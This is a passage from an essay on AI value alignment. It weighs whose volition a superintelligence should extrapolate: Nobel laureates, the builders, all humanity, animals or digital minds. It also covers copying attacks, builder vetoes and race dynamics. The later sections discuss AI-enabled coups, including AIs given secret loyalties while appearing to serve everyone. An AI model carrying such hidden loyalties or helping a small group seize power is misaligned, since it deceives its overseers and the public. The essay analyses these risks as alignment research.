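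The programmers could refuse to count minds created after a certain date. This would stop Dr. Evil if they chose the date before he had the idea, but it would also exclude children born later and innocent artificial people. They could instead count near-identical minds as one, but they would have to say how different two copies must become before each deserves a vote. Two uploads that start out almost the same might have little in common after fifty years apart. Rules that count heads also give persecutors a reason to reduce the number of their opponents before the deadline.

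Copying is less of a threat to protections that do not depend on numbers. If a heretic can stop the AI from counting a wish that she suffer, she can do so whether one man or a trillion copies of him hold that wish. But if a trillion copies each ask for an equal share of the galaxies, she would still get almost nothing beyond her guaranteed minimum.

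## Whose volition should be extrapolated, a trusted group's or everyone's?

The programmers could exclude Dr. Evil and all his copies by extrapolating only the volitions of people they trust. The optimistic LessWrong contributor from 2012 would have chosen the AI team. Another contributor wanted a group that outsiders might accept too, and suggested living Nobel laureates, excluding Peace Prize winners to keep the choice politically neutral.

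### The case for Nobel laureates

An AI may need a detailed record of a person's brain before it can extrapolate that person's volition. Laboratories that could scan one brain might not be able to afford seven billion scans, and the AI could not help because the scans would be needed before it was switched on. Some people would refuse to take part. If governments overrode them and the AI then found nothing that humanity agreed on, few people would put up with a second attempt. A failed trial with laureates would waste only money and some of their time.

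The contributor also expected a small group to produce a better result. Laureates have fairly similar ideas, so their wishes would conflict less. Humanity as a whole might agree on a future of endless, mindless pleasure, which would harm nobody but lose subtler goods, such as delight in understanding the world. More knowledge ought to correct this, and someone from a remote tribe who learned enough might end up wanting what the laureates want. But that requires the AI to extrapolate very well, and the contributor saw starting with people whose wishes were already refined as a safeguard in case it did not.

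Laureates also seemed safer to the contributor. Yudkowsky had admitted that most people might not turn out to be kind, and the contributor thought that a life devoted to science takes a civilized character. Extrapolating one person would be too risky, because that person might be a psychopath. A larger group reduces the danger by diluting the influence of psychopaths, but it doesn't exclude them. If one person in a hundred were a psychopath, a random thousand people would include about ten, and some bargaining rules would give those ten far more than a hundredth of the influence.

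Commenters on the proposal saw little reason to connect great science with good character. Laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, and CEV is already based on what people would want if they were more intelligent. The prizes largely go to work at Western universities, so the choice would not look neutral to people elsewhere. One commenter worried that a group of similar people with unusually large egos might share the same mistakes and have nobody to correct them. The contributor had conceded a similar risk, that all the laureates might fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

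A lottery would avoid these problems, as another commenter pointed out, and would still spare the programmers billions of scans. A random sample of a thousand people would represent large groups such as women or Muslims quite well, but it would probably leave out the speakers of a small language. A community of 80,000 people makes up only a hundred-thousandth of humanity, so the chance that the sample included even one of them would be about 1%. The programmers would have to sample a million people to include about ten.

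The practical argument also rests on a confusion between the people whose wishes count and the people whose brains the AI examines. The programmers could tell the AI to serve all of humanity and let it decide how many people it needs to study. Yudkowsky wanted an estimate of what a population would want, with a range of uncertainty, and he thought very rough models of individuals might be enough to predict some of it. Rough models would probably be worst at predicting unusual people, about whom the AI would have the least information. The AI should therefore be cautious when it knows little about a small group, since it would otherwise be guessing that the group's members want what their neighbours want.

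### Why not extrapolate only yourself?

Some readers thought the proposal didn't go far enough. They saw no reason for the AI's creators to extrapolate anyone's volition but their own, except as needed for political support. By the rule described earlier, a creator's own CEV already includes other people as far as the creator would want. If you join a group with ten people whose values can't be reconciled with yours, the group's CEV may well be abhorrent to you, while your own would still give those ten whatever consideration you thought they deserved.

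The 2012 participant who described himself as a coalition of competing parts accepted this only for a person with a single, consistent set of values. If he should exclude other people because their values conflict with his, each part of him should want to exclude most of the other parts for the same reason. A part might even do better if everyone's volition were extrapolated than if only his were. For example, if sympathy for strangers has a tenth of the influence within his own mind but a third across humanity, the sympathetic part of him should prefer CEV(humanity).

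His opponent replied that he had already decided which parts of his own brain counted as himself, and that adding a stranger's impulses could only corrupt the result. The participant doubted that most people had ever decided this consistently. He compared a mind to the United States, whose government can speak for the whole country on most days. If it proposed to join a world state, Montana might secede and New Yorkers might find that they had more in common with people in Tokyo, and the parts of a mind might separate in the same way. He concluded that nobody can exclude every objectionable value and still include a whole human being.

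This reply weakens the claim that a person's own CEV is a safe and obvious choice, but a selfish builder could accept it and still prefer his own conflicting parts to eight billion strangers. A better answer is that his rivals, like members of any small sect, can reason the same way, and he would presumably hate to live under most of their CEVs.

### Advice with the names removed

Yudkowsky held that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He imagined an objector called Dennis, who thinks he should own the world and anything else is unfair. Yudkowsky asked other people whether they wanted him to listen to Dennis. They could give him any general advice they liked, but he would delete their own names from it before reading it. Even a completely selfish person who could not have the world would then advise him to ignore people like Dennis.

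The thought experiment about careful al-Qaeda programmers applies the same test to people with a cause. The programmers ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same task, and they intend to follow that advice themselves. One would tell him to study the Qur'an and do what it says. Another objects that he would never agree, and might misinterpret it even if he did. They need advice that can correct errors a programmer doesn't know he is making, and the only argument likely to persuade him is that he would want them to follow the same advice. They conclude that they should tell him to extrapolate everyone's volition.

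Choosing a wise elite fails this test. Programmers who write their own standard of wisdom into an AI and have it look for leaders who meet that standard are, in Yudkowsky's words, "taking over the world by proxy". The al-Qaeda programmers would also look for wise men, but would find different ones. Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if humanity's best people were not good enough. The AI would then have to extrapolate them further, and if extrapolation can improve people that much, the AI could start with everyone.

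The contributor who favoured laureates was not persuaded. He agreed that he would rather al-Qaeda's programmers extrapolated the volition of all humanity than that of a panel of Islamist fanatics. But he knew who he was, so he was not behind a veil of ignorance, and he was happy to judge that the fanatics would be worse than humanity and the laureates better. He thought depriving people of a vote was a trivial harm compared with all the joy and suffering that a superintelligence might cause.

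A commenter replied that a programmer really is ignorant of something important, since he does not know which of his own moral beliefs are mistaken. This answers part of the objection, because someone who doubts his own values has a reason to consult people who do not share them. But he may still be confident that some people's values are worse than his, and he will often be right. The harder problem is that the fanatics are confident too, so a rule that lets confident people choose the base gives the choice to whichever of them finishes building the AI first.

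The contributor also treated losing the vote as a small harm compared with the outcome, but for people outside the group, the vote may affect the outcome. Without it, they have only derived respect and would be relying on physicists and chemists they have never met to want the right things for them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

Extrapolating everyone's volition might also prevent a fight. Arbital compares CEV to a method that two honest scientists can share. One believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other believes the mass is a million times smaller. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between. But they could agree to build an AI that evaluates evidence well and let it find the mass. They would find this easier to accept before the AI had announced an answer.

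People who disagree about values could agree to extrapolate everyone's volition. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her volition and Bob wants it to follow his. Nobody has computed the answer either would give, so Alice cannot win Carol over by pointing to the merits of hers. She has to convince Carol that Alice's volition will be closer to Carol's than Bob's will, and Carol could reasonably ask why the AI should not include Carol's own. Arbital calls including everyone a *Schelling point*, an option that people are likely to settle on without discussion because it stands out. People could agree on it years ahead and set up checks that hold whoever builds the AI to the agreement.

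Some rough numbers show why rivals might accept this. Suppose that ten projects are competing and have equal chances of winning. Each values its own CEV at 1, CEV(humanity) at 0.9 and a rival's CEV at 0.5. Competing is then worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

to each project, so all ten should prefer the agreement at 0.9. Now suppose that one project has pulled ahead and has a 90% chance of winning. Competing is worth 0.95 to it, and it no longer wants the agreement unless the race has more than about a 5% chance of ending in disaster for everyone. The argument from avoiding conflict therefore works well between equals but poorly on a project with a large lead, which is the one that will choose the base. This is a reason to make the agreement early.

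Yudkowsky set aside projects run by people like Dennis and projects too careless to fear their own mistakes. He did not know whether the remaining projects would have any real quarrel. He thought that as long as they did not know either, they could agree not to care.

Giving every living person equal weight may be a less natural choice than Arbital suggests. The reader who listed the rich woman, the old-fashioned man and the mother of many children also imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave everything where it was, and people would have fair complaints about either. Faster growth would resolve many of these complaints, but not those of people who want the world as a whole to go a certain way.

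### A veto for the builders

Arbital describes a compromise that extrapolates everyone's volition but lets the project's contributors refuse the result. It is meant for the case where 90% of humanity are would-be God-Emperors who would enjoy hurting artificial people.

The AI first works out CEV(humanity). It then extrapolates the joint volition of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and uses it to accept or reject the whole result. If the result is rejected, the AI extrapolates humanity's volition again, but leaves out every part of a person's volition that would neither consult other people nor care about their welfare if it had unchecked power. The AI uses the contributors' joint volition to accept or reject this second result, and shuts down safely if it is rejected too.

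The contributors can therefore bring about only three outcomes and cannot edit any of them. The AI also has to ignore two kinds of tactics: the people it extrapolates adjusting their wishes to get past the check, and the contributors rejecting a tolerable result in the hope of a better one later. The contributors judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow.

This check has an advantage over a Last Judge, who sees the future with today's prejudices, because extrapolated contributors would have outgrown those prejudices if the process works. But a project's funders and engineers are likely to include few members of persecuted groups. Those groups would be safe from a cruel majority only if the contributors cared enough about them to vote no, so this second line of defence also depends on derived respect.

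The justification for the second-round filter is that a man who would ignore everyone else if he had the power can't easily complain when others use their power to ignore that part of him. The filter also tries to remove the objectionable part of a person and keep the rest, which the participant in 2012 thought impossible. If those parts can't be separated, the AI would have to leave out whole people. It would also have to decide what counts as caring about someone's welfare. The believer who wants to stop his neighbours' marriage for the good of their souls would get through Harsanyi's filter, and he might pass this one too.

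### Animals and digital minds

Extrapolating the volition of all humanity still leaves out animals and future digital minds. CEV(humanity) gives them only derived respect, through what humans' extrapolated volitions want for them. Arbital offers three reasons for this. First, we might be wrong to think that animals matter, and if we are right, our extrapolated volitions will protect them anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things. Third, some people don't care about animals, and giving animals a vote would unfairly settle that disagreement in advance.

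Arbital admits that the first two reasons, that the programmers might be wrong to include others and that others might want terrible things, would also let them leave out most of humanity. Only the third reason separates humans from animals, because it depends on the fact that people, unlike cows, can support the project, let it go ahead or get angry with it. Arbital leaves out the dead on similar grounds. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, can't object to being left out, and the living can add him later if they think it right.

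But infants and members of uncontacted tribes can't support or oppose the project either, and Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people would be jerkish, that they will be present in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might take offence. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies that ignoring powerless animals is just as unfair. If people in an earlier century had decided whose volition to extrapolate, they would have left out many humans whom we now include without hesitation. We would wish they had considered the moral reasons rather than what their neighbours would accept.

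Moret compares CEV(humanity) with an AI that extrapolates only men's volition, or only that of the chief executive of the company that builds it. Nearly everyone would reject both, because women should not have to rely on the chance that men would care about them a great deal after enough reflection. Under CEV(humanity), animals and digital minds would have to rely on humans in the same way, with less reason for confidence. Humans already raise and kill animals in factory farms, causing them terrible suffering for a small gain in taste. If men had treated women like that, an AI that extrapolated only men's volition would look far more dangerous.

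The possible scale of suffering is also larger. A civilization that spread life to other planets because it liked nature might also spread the suffering of wild animals. An AI might run detailed research simulations containing minds that can suffer, or use suffering to control its own subprograms. Such minds would be easy to copy, and the people responsible might never learn that these minds could feel anything. Moret thinks that even a small chance of suffering on this scale is a very strong reason to extend the base.

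Under Moret's alternative, the AI would extrapolate the volition of every being that has a reasonable chance of being sentient. New beings would be included as soon as they existed. Moret rejects an AI that tries to satisfy whoever will exist after it acts, because it could meet that goal by creating huge numbers of minds that are very easy to please. Instead, the beings already included would decide which new minds the AI creates, knowing that the new minds' volitions will also count. If the AI still created minds that suffered, their wish to stop suffering would count immediately.

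This would work against an AI that is careless about the minds it makes. It does less to stop Dr. Evil, who makes his trillion copies before the AI starts, when nobody in the base can object. It would also turn humans into a minority. Moret is not worried about predators that want to hunt, because he thinks their victims' wish to avoid suffering would be far stronger. That may be true, but it protects people only from suffering. Extrapolated insects might want most of the Earth's surface without wanting anyone to suffer, and humans who wanted to keep it would be badly outnumbered. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant asked whether anyone would prefer a half-human, half-spider CEV to an entirely human one, and a supporter of a wider base said no.

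It is also unclear what an extrapolated squirrel would be. Moret argues that humans, too, lack the abilities to work out their own volitions, and that the AI supplies them in both cases. But most humans have some idea of the person they would like to become, and a squirrel may have none. The AI would then have to choose how the squirrel should develop, and the result might depend more on that choice than on the squirrel.

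The case for protecting animals seems stronger than the case for giving them votes. A limit on what the AI may do to any sentient being would protect animals without requiring anyone to guess their preferences about matters far beyond their own lives. Moret is unsure that programmers should attempt his proposal. They might get it slightly wrong and create vast numbers of digital minds whose suffering the AI failed to recognize. They might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

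### When a smaller coalition is enough

In the 2025 discussion, one participant said that people who wanted to include animals were confusing morality with game theory. On his view, the extrapolation base consists of those whose cooperation is needed to build the AI. Each of us would prefer that it follow our own values alone, but we accept other people's because we have to work with them. Humans are a natural coalition, he argued, because together they control what future AIs will care about. Nobody has to bargain with animals, which he said will get their share of the future from the humans who love them. He added that powerful AI systems might have to be included if humans needed their cooperation.

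This explains the line between humans and animals better than Arbital does, but it does very little for powerless humans. If people belong in the base because others need their cooperation, then infants, uncontacted tribes and most persecuted minorities do not belong there. Another participant objected that real bargaining would give much more weight to heads of state and the staff of AI companies. He thought a few powerful people would probably settle on some improvised division, and he knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world equal weight.

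The first participant answered that equal weight was still the easiest rule to agree on, and that arguing over a better one could restart the race to build the AI first. A third thought that weaker people had the best chance of defending themselves if they all asked for this same simple rule. If vegans insisted on including animals, others on including their ancestors, and others on including trees, they would never unite behind anything, and the strong would do as they liked.

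People outside the group also need some way to make the strong listen. One participant argued that liberal governments spread because free and educated people were too productive to waste, and that this might not last. Rulers who could replace their workers and soldiers with machines would have less to lose by ignoring their people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could have a workforce of AIs loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that appear to serve everyone, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

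Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, says that the people most likely to attempt such a coup, even in established democracies, are leaders of the foremost AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They are also the people best placed to choose an extrapolation base. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a coup will require considerably fewer people once other companies' models, and eventually open ones, are as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because a small team could then disrupt important computer systems. Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing one, so this is weak evidence about who could take over. But if the base includes only people whose help the builders need, it would shrink if they needed fewer people.

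The contributor who proposed laureates imagined conscientious programmers looking for the wisest people they could find, but a general who had just taken power would also call his group trustworthy, and would probably put himself in it. Fear of such people can also lead others to seek power. In the LessWrong comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested that leaders might respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories and racing harder against foreign rivals. Another agreed that people who fear the other side will seize power start to want more of it themselves, but pointed out that only one person or a small, close group can win, and that any given person's chance of winning is tiny.

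A simple rule is also easier to check. The participant who defended equal weight in 2025 expected outsiders to want to inspect the AI's instructions, which would favour short ones. People in many countries could understand an instruction to give every living person the same weight, and could notice if someone had changed it. They would find it much harder to tell whether a long list of special weights was fair, or who had added the last few lines. But if the builders had given the AI a secret loyalty, it would not be following the instructions that everyone had inspected.
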